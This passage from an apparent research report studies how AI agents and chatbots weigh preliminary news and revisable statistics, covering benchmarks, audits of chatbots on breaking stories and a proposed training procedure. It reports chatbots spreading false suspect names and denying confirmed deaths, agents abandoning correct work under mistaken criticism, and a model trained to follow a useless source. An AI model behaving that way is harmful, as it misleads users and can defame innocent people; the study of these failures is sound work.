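| Carry on without repairing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore them | 1.99 | 0 |

Going back to the first conflict did about as well as starting again, but it threw away far less work and needed fewer repairs (0.8 per run instead of 3.4). It used more computation, at about 137,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per run, compared with 117,000 for a restart. Its main benefit would be fewer bookings to cancel and fewer apologies to send. Carrying on without going back worked equally well when the user only added a requirement, but it scored lower when the user narrowed the task (1.92, compared with 2.72 for going back).

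In every test, the new instructions contradicted a step that the agent could repair with some effort, such as sending an email that it could later correct. StreamBench therefore doesn't measure how much harm results when new instructions contradict a step that the agent can't repair.

The benchmark also revises the user's instructions rather than the facts. A new instruction settles what the user wants, but a correction to a report may itself be wrong or too small to matter. If BLS changes the −6,000 to −10,000 in January, the wholesaler's agent has no reason to change the spring order. It should update its estimate, check whether a different order would now be better, and go back only if so. To know where to go back to, it also needs to know which of its steps relied on the old figure. SafeActBench keeps this kind of information in an evidence ledger, but the agent never sees it.

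### The cost of endless checking

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, tested what happens to agents that verify everything. In her game, four agents try to escape from a room with a four-part password, and each agent knows only one part. An agent can pay a coin to check another part itself, or it can volunteer a password. A wrong password kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates one agent at random.

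Three of the agents were copies of the model under test. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could decide how reliable it was. She measured how often each model checked other agents' parts when it had no memory of earlier games, and compared that with how often it checked after playing repeatedly with a fourth agent that was always right. The last two columns come from games in which the fourth agent was sometimes wrong.

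| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, reliable partner | Survival | Deaths from indecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 84.4% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 83.6% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 83.4% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 74.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 74.0% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 43.8% | 99% |

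Four models cut their checking by about 60 to 85 percent once the partner had proved reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking almost everything, and more than half of its agents died, nearly always because nobody had volunteered.

Only one model behaved this way, and the rules of the game penalized it for doing so. The team lost one life for a wrong password and one for a round without a password, so it had little reason to wait. In the port example, by contrast, the agent stood to lose 150 by acting on a false report and only 20 by waiting on a true one. Chen's result shows that an agent can fail by continuing to gather evidence when more of it is no longer worth the delay, as the formula for acting now or later also implies, but it isn't evidence that agents should check less in general.

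Her experiment also shows how models react when a source with a good or unknown record makes mistakes. After one mistake in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48 percent of its checks at the partner that had made it, up from 7 percent without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28 percent, up from 3 percent. The two Claude models kept spreading their checks over the whole team. An agent that spread its suspicion like this would distrust every news outlet after one of them corrected a story.

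The timing of the mistakes also mattered. When the partner was wrong in the first two games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57 percent of its checks at that partner in the games where the partner was right. When the same number of mistakes came four games apart, the figure was 24 percent. Opus 4.6 showed a smaller difference in the same direction. An agent with this habit could badly misread an archive of payroll data, where a single benchmark error appears as twelve monthly revisions in a row, although mistakes that come together sometimes do have a lasting common cause.

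### Recording the evidence first

Criticism can also make an agent give up correct work. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tests a remedy based on the poker player and author Annie Duke's advice to write down what you believe, and why, before you learn how a decision turned out. Before the agent reads the user's reply, it lists its main claims, the checks that support each one, and its confidence in them. A rule then determines its response. If the agent was confident and the complaint is vague, it keeps its work and asks what exactly is wrong. If the complaint is specific, the agent investigates. If it was unsure of the claim, it fixes the problem or asks for details.

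In one experiment, five Gemini models received 15 correct reports or calculations with mistaken criticism, and five flawed ones with a valid correction. The table shows the totals for all five models.

| Method | Correct drafts spoiled | Flawed drafts fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written after reading the criticism | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written before reading the criticism | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

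The record contained the same kind of content in both cases, so most of the difference came from the timing. Bui argues that an agent that has already read a complaint writes a weaker record that agrees with the complaint. The experiment had only 25 flawed drafts, too few to rule out that the method also blocks some valid corrections. The record didn't help the strongest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, which spoiled none of its 15 correct drafts without a record and one with a record.

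Bui used exam questions to compare the method with prompts that told the model to stand firm. Stronger prompts made the models resist more mistaken hints but also reject more valid ones. Because the record gives each claim its own confidence, a model could defend one part of its work and change another.

Writing the record too soon can do harm. When smaller models began a financial analysis with a wrong calculation, the record made them hold on to the mistake even after they received a useful hint. During unfinished coding work, Bui got better results by having the agent write a record only when it was less than 90 percent confident that its work was complete and correct. Agents also sometimes copied a user's mistaken complaint into a later record as fact. A port agent could make the same mistake if it noted "terminal on fire" at 8:50 without including the time or saying that the report came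 from a dockworker.

The mistaken criticism in these tests was usually an objection without evidence, whereas a BLS revision contains new evidence. The wholesaler's agent should therefore expect to change its estimate on 8 January, however carefully it recorded the old one. If its record from 4 December lists the expected gain of 46,000 jobs, the weight of 0.46 it gave the first release, and the number of pans it therefore cut from the order, the agent can replace the old estimate and check how much of the cut still makes sense.

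## How deployed chatbots have handled breaking news

Ashkinaze's team tested whether models could tell reliable outlets from unreliable ones by giving them each report with the outlet's name. A chatbot in public use first has to find the report, which means deciding whether to search the web and choosing among the results, before it writes an answer. If it gets the port fire wrong at 8:50, it may have failed to search, relied on old training data, used a bad page, or given a good page too much or too little weight. Only the last is an error in judging evidence, and each of the four needs a different fix.

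### Same-day questions

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on fresh news in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they had a language model write 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's articles on six regional services of BBC News. They put all 2,100 questions to six chatbots with web search switched on. Each question had five options and asked for a detail such as a figure, a place or the exact words of a quotation.

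For four of the chatbots they also altered questions about US and Canadian news so that each contained a small false premise.

| Chatbot | Same-day questions, correct | False-premise questions, correct | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
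| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The scores in the first column are high partly because the chatbots were given answer options. On 6 April the team asked one day's questions both ways, and average accuracy fell from 86.9 percent with options to about 70 or 71 percent without them, depending on which language model did the grading. Accuracy fell by 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for GPT-4o mini. Few people give a chatbot five options to choose from, so the lower figure is closer to ordinary use.

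Accuracy also depended on the region. It was between 88.9 and 91.3 percent for five of the services and 79.3 percent for Hindi, where every chatbot did worst. The chatbots read Hindi well enough. They tended to find English pages on the same topic with different details. BBC Hindi had reported, for example, that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources put the share at 10 to 12 percent, and a chatbot that found those sources answered from them. (Part of the gap came from the topics BBC Hindi covers, such as local news, which the chatbots handled badly in every language.)

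Suzgun and colleagues investigated the causes of errors further than most auditors did. With search switched off, accuracy on the US and Canadian questions fell by 31 to 46 points, to between 51 and 61 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They also had three language models sort all 1,497 wrong answers by cause. The chatbot had found nothing relevant enough in 38.8 percent of cases, and had found a page on the right topic but with different details in 32.7 percent. It had overridden what it found with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs in only 8.2 percent, the category closest to over-discounting a good source. These shares are approximate because all three models agreed on just over half of the errors.

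The false-premise questions matter for preliminary news because a user may repeat an early report that has since changed. For example, someone who missed the noon correction might ask when the burned terminal will reopen. One test question was based on a BBC report that the White House had begun or completed 53 percent of the policies in a document called Project 2025. The figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform, but the altered question attributed it to the Heritage Foundation. The correct answer was "insufficient information to answer", and 53 percent was among the other options.

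This scoring may be too harsh. A chatbot that chose 53 percent and pointed out the wrong attribution would have helped the user but been marked wrong. That could partly explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed 78 percent of the false premises but had only 46 percent accuracy. It explains little of GPT-5's result, because GPT-5 did not point out 64 percent of the false premises. Each chatbot answered only 100 such questions, all in English, and the researchers treat the results as suggestive.

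### Audits with other measures

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated the answers, which the assistants had produced in late May and early June 2025.

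That figure can't be compared with Suzgun's 88 percent average accuracy to show progress, partly because it includes more than factual errors. The most common problem was sourcing, such as a link to a page that didn't support the claim, which affected 31 percent of answers, while significant inaccuracies affected 20 percent. A written answer of several paragraphs also offers more chances for error than a choice among five options. The study is more useful for comparing questions. Excluding sourcing, the journalists found significant problems in 47 percent of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which had kept changing, and in 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

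NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asks chatbots about false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims in 18 percent of answers in August 2024 and 35 percent in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). If all the other answers rejected the claim, correct rejections also rose, from 51 to 65 percent, so answering every question made the chatbots both wrong and right more often. By January 2026, the rate of repeated false claims was just over 28 percent for eleven chatbots, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

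Results were better still in July 2026. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 recent false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them and left a story unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. NPR counted a late warning as a failure. Meta AI, for instance, presented an invented story about Ukrainian soldiers as a French magazine's reporting and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

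Every claim in the NewsGuard and NPR tests was false, so a chatbot that denied everything would have earned a perfect score. Most of NPR's claims were also deliberate propaganda rather than honest early reports.

The evaluation company Forum AI tested chatbots on more than 3,100 ordinary news questions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, about 30 percent of answers contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9 percent for ChatGPT, 25 for Gemini, 41 for Claude and 43 for Grok. Suzgun's ranking is quite different, with Grok 4 ten points ahead of GPT-5. The model versions and question formats differed, so neither ranking is a safe basis for choosing a chatbot. Claude had the best average source quality in Forum AI's test despite its many errors, which suggests that finding good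 pages isn't always enough when the answer is long.

The most recent of these tests dates from July 2026, so none of them covers the models released that autumn.

### Before and after a correction

In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing whether corrections change chatbots' answers, which is closer to the port agent's problem at noon. Before publishing each article debunking a claim, its reporters asked three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok a neutral question about the claim, and they asked again after publication.

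In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after. Many involved more than one chatbot, so counting each chatbot separately gives 60 wrong answers before publication and 7 after.

| Chatbot | Wrong before | Same error after | New error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 | 0 |
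| ChatGPT 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 6 | 1 |

All three chatbots that had accepted a fake photo of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real corrected themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept describing an AI-generated image of the Earth as a real photo from the Artemis II mission. Grok stopped attributing an invented remark to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

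Assuming Full Fact repeated every question, 54 of the 60 wrong answers (90 percent) disappeared. The corrections may not explain all of that change, because chatbots also change their answers from one day to the next for no visible reason. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a separate project that put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, found a handful of clear inconsistencies. The before-and-after test can't separate the two effects because it had no comparison group of false claims that nobody had debunked. Better evidence that the corrections had an effect is that several of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles. Full Fact did not publish the total number of questions, so the error rate can't be calculated.

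The companies objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used its developer interface rather than the ordinary ChatGPT product, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said the Gemini models tested were out of date and that its own retest on the Gemini website had "consistently debunked" the claims. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when the fact checks were already online, so the retest shows little about how Gemini would have answered on the first day.

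Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment that also suggests corrections work once a model has them. When researchers gave models summaries of relevant articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the best setup's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Fact checks are easy corrections to use, however, because they identify a claim and label it false. When BLS revises a payroll figure or a hospital lowers a death toll, the new number usually appears without a statement that the old one was wrong, and pages with the old number stay online.

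Most of Full Fact's examples were fakes or old pictures with new captions, so most of the errors came from trusting the material too much. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite error when it labelled real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and it did so again after the correction.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, Wired asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity why the United States had done this, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*.

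Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* describes how chatbots responded when asked about the invasion. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied it and suggested that any such reports came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Claude first said it had no record of an invasion as of January 2025, when its training data ended, but then searched, listed ten news sources and summarized the morning's events. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Gemini also got it right.

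ChatGPT's mistake must have come from either not searching or rejecting what its search returned. Wired blamed stale training data, which for ChatGPT ended in September 2024, but Claude's was also about a year old. A lack of good sources can't explain the mistake either, because Claude found plenty at the same hour.

When Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the question again on 5 January, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. The center's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (CJR, 2026) argues that the earlier failure came from the automatic system that decides when a question needs a search, since OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. This is the most plausible explanation, though nobody outside OpenAI has seen a log of the first attempt. The explanation for Perplexity's failure is firmer, because a spokesperson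 told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore spent less computation on it.

Without a search, ChatGPT had no record of the raid, but that doesn't explain why it denied the raid so confidently. Its training data ended in September 2024, so it would contain no trace of a January 2026 raid whether or not one took place. That absence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed the estimated probability of a raid. The denial gave too little weight to the user's question, which was the only new evidence ChatGPT had.

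It is unclear how much a user's question should count as evidence that the event it presupposes happened. Suzgun's altered questions also described events that a chatbot couldn't have known about from training, but the right response to those was to doubt the user. A chatbot that learned from the Maduro case to accept whatever a user presupposes would do worse on them. A search could have settled the Maduro question in seconds, but without one a chatbot can't tell the two situations apart, and the only defensible answer is that it doesn't know.

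### The Charlie Kirk shooting

Within two days after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University on Wednesday 10 September 2025, chatbots denied his death after officials had confirmed it and named suspects whom officials had not identified. The timeline draws on an analysis by CBS News, Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'*, a record in the AI Incident Database, and *Fact-checking false claims about shooter’s identity in Charlie Kirk shooting* (Abels, Tuquero and Briceño, 2025). These accounts mostly give the part of the day rather than the hour.

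| Time | What officials had made public | What chatbots wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | Kirk's death | Grok called the video of the shooting a "meme edit" and Kirk "fine and active as ever" |
| Thursday morning | No suspect's name | Grok accepted that Kirk was dead but still mentioned an unrelated "meme video" |
| Rest of Thursday | Still no name by late afternoon | In a dozen posts over the whole day, Grok described Kirk as alive, and Perplexity's account on X did the same |
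| Late Thursday evening | No name | Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, identified a student who had questioned Kirk as the FBI's person of interest |
| Friday morning | The governor of Utah named Tyler Robinson | Google's false statement was gone; Grok gave contradictory answers about Robinson's party registration |

Before the governor's announcement, Grok also named the wrong man as the suspect in ten posts that CBS News found. It eventually posted that the identification was wrong, but users were already circulating the man's name and face.

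The denials had more than one cause. In one of Wednesday's replies, Grok mentioned that several news outlets and President Trump had confirmed the death, but still treated the news as satire. Another search or a better source would not have helped, because the reply already included good evidence. This is the clearest case of a chatbot giving too little weight to sources it had found. Outsiders can't tell whether Grok had seen the confirmations when it wrote the replies that didn't mention them.

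A better search couldn't have found the suspect's name, because no good source for it existed until Friday morning. The chatbots that gave false names drew on poor sources, or misread decent ones, and then stated the result as fact. Google acknowledged that its system might have "misinterpreted web content". This is plausible, since many accurate articles would have mentioned the student who spoke to Kirk just before the shots.

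The correct answer on Thursday was that the authorities had named nobody. A chatbot should have withheld any rumoured name, even one that was probably right, because a man whom thousands of strangers take for a murderer can suffer serious and lasting harm, and a curious user loses almost nothing by waiting a day. Under the earlier rule for irreversible acts, the chatbot would have to be close to 100 percent sure of a name before giving it.

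Grok also went back to describing Kirk as alive after conceding that official statements had confirmed his death, according to Futurism. Grok writes each reply separately, using its own search results and whatever users in that thread have posted, so at any given hour some replies could be right and others wrong without any belief having changed. To track a correction, an auditor would have to ask the same question many times an hour and record the share of correct answers. CBS News counted the false posts it found, but not Grok's total replies.

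Three months later Grok spread another false name, but this time someone had invented it deliberately. The first reports of an attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney came at 6:45 p.m. local time on Sunday 14 December 2025, and a video soon showed a bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestling a gun from one of the attackers. EBU's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* explains that someone registered a web address that same day, made the site look like a national news outlet, and published a fake hospital interview with the bystander, whom it called "Edward Crabtree". Grok repeated the name and also described the real video as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree. The Australian news agency AAP published a correction on Monday (Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*).

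The outlet that published the Crabtree story was less than a day old and had no error record, but the story could be judged without one. According to the article, its hero even set out for his walk on Saturday, a day before the attack.

### Scores against the news of the day

An audit run on the day news breaks can only check chatbots' answers against that day's reporting. Suzgun and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the BBC article. In one case the article gave an audience of "about six million viewers" when the underlying figures averaged 4.95 million, so the audit would have marked a chatbot wrong for working out the better number. If the BBC reported twelve deaths in the morning and nine in the evening, the correct answer to a question based on the morning article would still be twelve. Grok 4's 95 percent therefore measures how well it reproduced early reports, not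 how many of those reports were accurate or whether Grok would have warned users about the ones that weren't. The team has released its questions and the chatbots' answers, so others could rescore the answers against the corrected articles.

NewsGuard, NPR and Full Fact knew how each story turned out, but they chose the stories because the claims were false or misleading. A chatbot could do well on Suzgun's ordinary questions by believing every report, or on NewsGuard's by doubting every report. Neither kind of test matches an agent's situation at 8:50, when most early reports are roughly right, some need a correction, and nothing on the page shows which ones.

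Suzgun's method does not reward a chatbot for saying how uncertain a figure is. Suppose an auditor had used it on 4 December 2026 and asked how many jobs US employers added in November. "They cut 6,000" would have counted as correct and received the same score as an answer that also gave the standard error and the date of the next revision, though the wholesaler's agent could do something sensible with the second answer.

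## How agents can be trained to discount revisable signals

Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward, so a developer first has to decide how a good agent would treat an early report. A reward based on Suzgun's news scores, for example, would reinforce a chatbot for repeating the −6,000 figure without its standard error.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document that describes how they want their models to behave, and Anthropic also uses its document directly in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to be sceptical of content from unreliable websites and to take special care before destructive actions. It also warns against "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help, and treats an unhelpful answer as having real downsides rather than as a safe default.

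OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty now includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, and minimizing harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new rule that a model should treat the side effects of its actions "as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if the task looks like a simulation or a training run. But he notes that users can now override the principle on controlling and communicating side effects.

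None of these passages covers preliminary data, or how far a model should move toward a figure that its publisher expects to change. The wholesaler's agent could follow all of them and still give the −6,000 a weight of 0.1 or of 1. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases, and an early report that calls for a costly action is a difficult case. Publishing a principle also doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

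A developer therefore needs a more exact target. The developer can use the weight formula as the target for the agent's belief and the comparison between acting now and waiting as the target for its action.

### First releases as training inputs

A forecasting model can learn from its training data to give a signal the wrong weight. In *The Use and Abuse of Real-Time Data in Economic Forecasting* (2003), Evan Koenig, Sheila Dolmas and Jeremy Piger argued that a model that will forecast from first releases of economic data should also be trained on first releases.

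The usual practice was to fit a model on the latest version of the data, in which the older figures have gone through years of revisions and the newest have gone through hardly any. Koenig, Dolmas and Piger compared this with two alternatives. One used only first releases, and the other used, for each past date, the figures available on that date. Their model, which predicted GDP growth from monthly employment, industrial production and retail sales, forecast better with either alternative.

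The earlier GDP example shows why. Suppose the wholesaler's sales run 2 percent above normal for each point of GDP growth above the 2.0 percent average. A model fitted on final growth figures will correctly learn a slope of 2. But if the first release is the final value plus noise and should get a weight of 0.69, a model fitted on first releases will learn a slope of 2 × 0.69, or 1.38.

When BEA publishes a first release of 0.0 percent, the model trained on revised data predicts sales 4 percent below normal, and the one trained on first releases predicts 2.8 percent below. Over many quarters, noise in the releases gives the revised-data model a typical error of 2.0 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the first-release model. The growth figures in the revised-data model's training data contained no noise, so it learned to treat every release as fully accurate.

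If the revisions are pure news, both models learn a slope of 2, so using revised data does not distort the weight. The gain from using the right vintages therefore depends on the series. Agyekum and Obese found no clear difference when they forecast consumer price inflation, which agencies hardly revise.

A developer can make the same mistake with a language model by building practice tasks from today's database. In a task dated February 2025, the agent would see that US employers had cut 48,000 jobs in January, when the figure published at the time was a gain of 143,000. It would learn to act on a figure that nobody had then, and it would never see a figure revised. The developer should put the first release in the prompt and use the later value for scoring.

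### Rewards for agreement and rewards for accuracy

Even with the right data, a badly chosen reward can make an agent trust a useless source. Guo and colleagues showed this by training a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 800 artificial questions with four possible answers each. They sometimes added a hint from one of two sources. The weak source was right 25 percent of the time, no better than guessing, and the strong one about 47.5 percent.

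In the first stage, the model learned to treat both sources correctly, so a hint from the weak one did not change its answers. In the second stage, the researchers rewarded it for choosing the hinted answer, whichever source the hint came from and whether or not it was right. They also penalized the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. At the theoretical optimum,

added log-odds of the hinted answer = reward / penalty weight = 1/0.6 = 1.67

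If the model had considered all four answers equally likely, this would raise its probability for the weak source's answer from 25 to 64 percent, and for the strong source's answer from 47.5 to 83 percent. When Guo and colleagues examined the model after 5,000 training updates, it followed the weak source substantially, though less than the strong one. Its answers to questions without hints had also changed, although the second stage contained no such questions. A carelessly designed reward can therefore distort an agent's prior as well as its response to reports.

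The experiment shows that a model can learn to weight its sources correctly and then stop doing so. It doesn't prove that commercial models became too trusting this way, because Guo and colleagues had no access to those models' training records. A reward for correct answers would have removed the cause of the problem in the experiment, since following the weak source would have earned no more than ignoring it. A reward for disagreeing with early reports would teach the agent to discount them too much.

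But rewarding only correct answers doesn't teach an agent to state its uncertainty. An agent that thinks there is a 70 percent chance of a terminal fire would do best to state flatly that the terminal is burning. A *proper scoring rule* fixes this, because an agent gets the highest expected score under such a rule by reporting exactly what it believes. The best-known example for yes-or-no questions is the negative Brier score:

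reward = −(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the reported probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An agent that believes the event is 70 percent likely can expect a score of −0.21 if it reports 70 percent, −0.25 if it reports 50, and −0.30 if it reports 100.

Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added this score to an ordinary reward for correct answers:

reward = *c* − (*p* − *c*)²

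where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p* is the model's stated confidence in its answer. The models' confidence came closer to their actual success rate with no loss of accuracy, while training on correctness alone made it a worse guide. Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on prediction-market questions and news headlines, and it matched or beat much larger models of the time in accuracy. Outcomes that arrive late and partly by luck can therefore still train a forecaster. Neither experiment tested how a model treats a figure that its source will revise.

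### Credit for the decision to check

An agent's final result gives little information about which of its steps mattered. If the port agent reads six news sites and the port authority's page before it makes a good decision, a reward for the outcome encourages all seven steps equally.

In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to reward each of an agent's steps by its own contribution. Their training software returns to a saved point in the agent's work and restores its tools to their earlier state. From there, the same unchanged agent finishes the task twice, once after the step it chose and once after an alternative. The difference between the two final scores estimates what the step was worth.

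To save computation, the software replays only some steps and predicts the value of the rest. When it does replay a step, it uses

credit = prediction + (observed difference − prediction) / probability of a replay

Suppose the software predicts a value of 0.2 for a step whose replays show a difference of 1, and it replays such steps a quarter of the time. The step gets a credit of 3.4 when the software replays it and 0.2 otherwise. These credits average to the correct value of 1, but individual credits can be far off.

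Meng and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer questions that required facts from several passages. An answer counted only if it was correct and the agent had found all the supporting evidence. The trained agent succeeded on 56.71 percent of questions in one set and 36.82 percent in a harder one, which was 4.19 and 3.86 percentage points higher than an agent trained in a simpler way on the same amount of replay.

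For the port agent, the software could return to 8:50 and compare checking the port authority's page with booking at once. This would work in a simulation or an archive, but the software can't replay a real booking. The reward would also need to take speed into account. Meng's agents worked with fixed passages and earned nothing for a quick answer, so the same reward would teach the port agent to collect complete evidence even after the cheapest space had gone.

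### Ideal answers and reliability tags

A developer who knows how an ideal reasoner would answer can train an agent to imitate those answers. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) call this *Bayesian teaching*. In each of five rounds, their models recommended one of three flights to a simulated traveller. The models had to infer from the traveller's choices whether price, duration or something else mattered most. The teacher was a program that used Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the traveller's preferences. Its early recommendations were often wrong because one or two choices reveal little about those preferences.

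Models trained on the teacher's recommendations did better than models trained on the flights the traveller really preferred. They also improved at recommending hotels and products, without being trained on either. A likely reason is that the models could learn from the teacher's early mistakes how much a reasonable person could infer from the evidence so far, whereas training on the correct answers rewarded guesses that this evidence could not justify.

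The difference also matters for first releases. In the GDP example, a release of 0.0 percent with a prior of 2.0 should lead to an estimate of 0.6. A Bayesian teacher gives the agent 0.6 every time, while an agent trained on final values might see 1.4 in one case and −0.3 in another, and has to work out the average itself. But a Bayesian teacher needs the correct weight. In a simulation the developer sets it, while for real statistics someone has to estimate it from past revisions. Shao and colleagues mention one project that uses Bayesian targets to train models on relayed reports, with each report's origin stated in advance, which is close to the problem of the dozen sites quoting one dockworker.

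The text a model learns from can also carry signs of reliability. In *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced famous people's names with made-up aliases and trained models on statements about who each alias stood for. They added one random string of characters to statements that were consistent with the training questions and a different string to statements that were not. They then trained the models on new statements with the same two markers but no questions. The models made more use of the new statements that had the marker previously used for consistent statements.

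Developers could similarly mark every economic figure in the training text with its publication date and vintage. This might reduce the mixing of first releases and revised values that Crane and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It would probably help less when an agent reads a new report, because the experiment concerned what models learn in training. An agent also can't learn the difference between a weight of 0.5 and one of 0.9 from a marker that means only "reliable" or "unreliable".

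### A proposed training procedure

The proposed procedure below combines these findings, but nobody has yet tested it as a whole. Each training episode has five steps.

1. The training software picks a series and a past date at random.
2. It shows the agent the first release published on that date, earlier forecasts, and the record of revisions as it stood then.
3. The agent gives its best estimate of a specified later value, with a standard deviation.
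4. It chooses among actions with stated costs, including the option to wait.
5. The software scores the estimate and the action separately against the later value, and subtracts whatever the agent lost by waiting.

For the estimate *m* and standard deviation *σ*, a suitable proper score is

belief score = −ln *σ* − (later value − *m*)² / (2*σ*²)

Suppose the software picks late July 2026, when BEA's first estimate of second-quarter growth was 1.5 percent, and has the agent predict the third estimate, due in September. The agent's prior was 2.5 percent. Judging from BEA's record, revisions between these estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.65 points. Assume that past revisions also show no bias or predictable direction, so the release should get a weight of 1.

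The wholesaler has a large autumn order with the factory. If growth turns out to be below 2 percent, cancelling now saves $50,000 and cancelling in September saves $35,000. If growth is 2 percent or more, cancelling loses $80,000 in sales. An agent that reads the record correctly estimates a 78 percent chance that growth is below 2 percent. On average, cancelling now is worth about $21,000 and waiting is worth about $27,000, so the agent should wait.

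In September, BEA published a third estimate of 2.2 percent. The table shows how four agents would have scored. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars, relative to keeping the order.

| Agent | Estimate | Standard deviation | Belief score | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the revision record | 1.50 | 0.65 | −0.15 | Wait | 0 |
| Treats the release as settled | 1.50 | 0.10 | −22.2 | Cancel now | −80 |
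| Always uses a weight of 0.69 | 1.81 | 0.65 | +0.25 | Wait | 0 |
| Hedges everything | 1.50 | 3.00 | −1.13 | Wait | 0 |

The overconfident agent does worst on both scores. Its score of −22.2 would overwhelm every other episode in a training batch, so a developer might prefer the continuous ranked probability score, which is also proper but grows only linearly with the error when the miss is large.

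Waiting was right here, but the training procedure must not teach the agent to always wait. If BEA's revisions had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, the chance of growth below 2 percent would be 95 percent. Cancelling now would then be worth $44,000 and waiting $33,000. An agent that waited anyway would usually receive a payoff $15,000 lower than if it had cancelled immediately.

### How the procedure could go wrong

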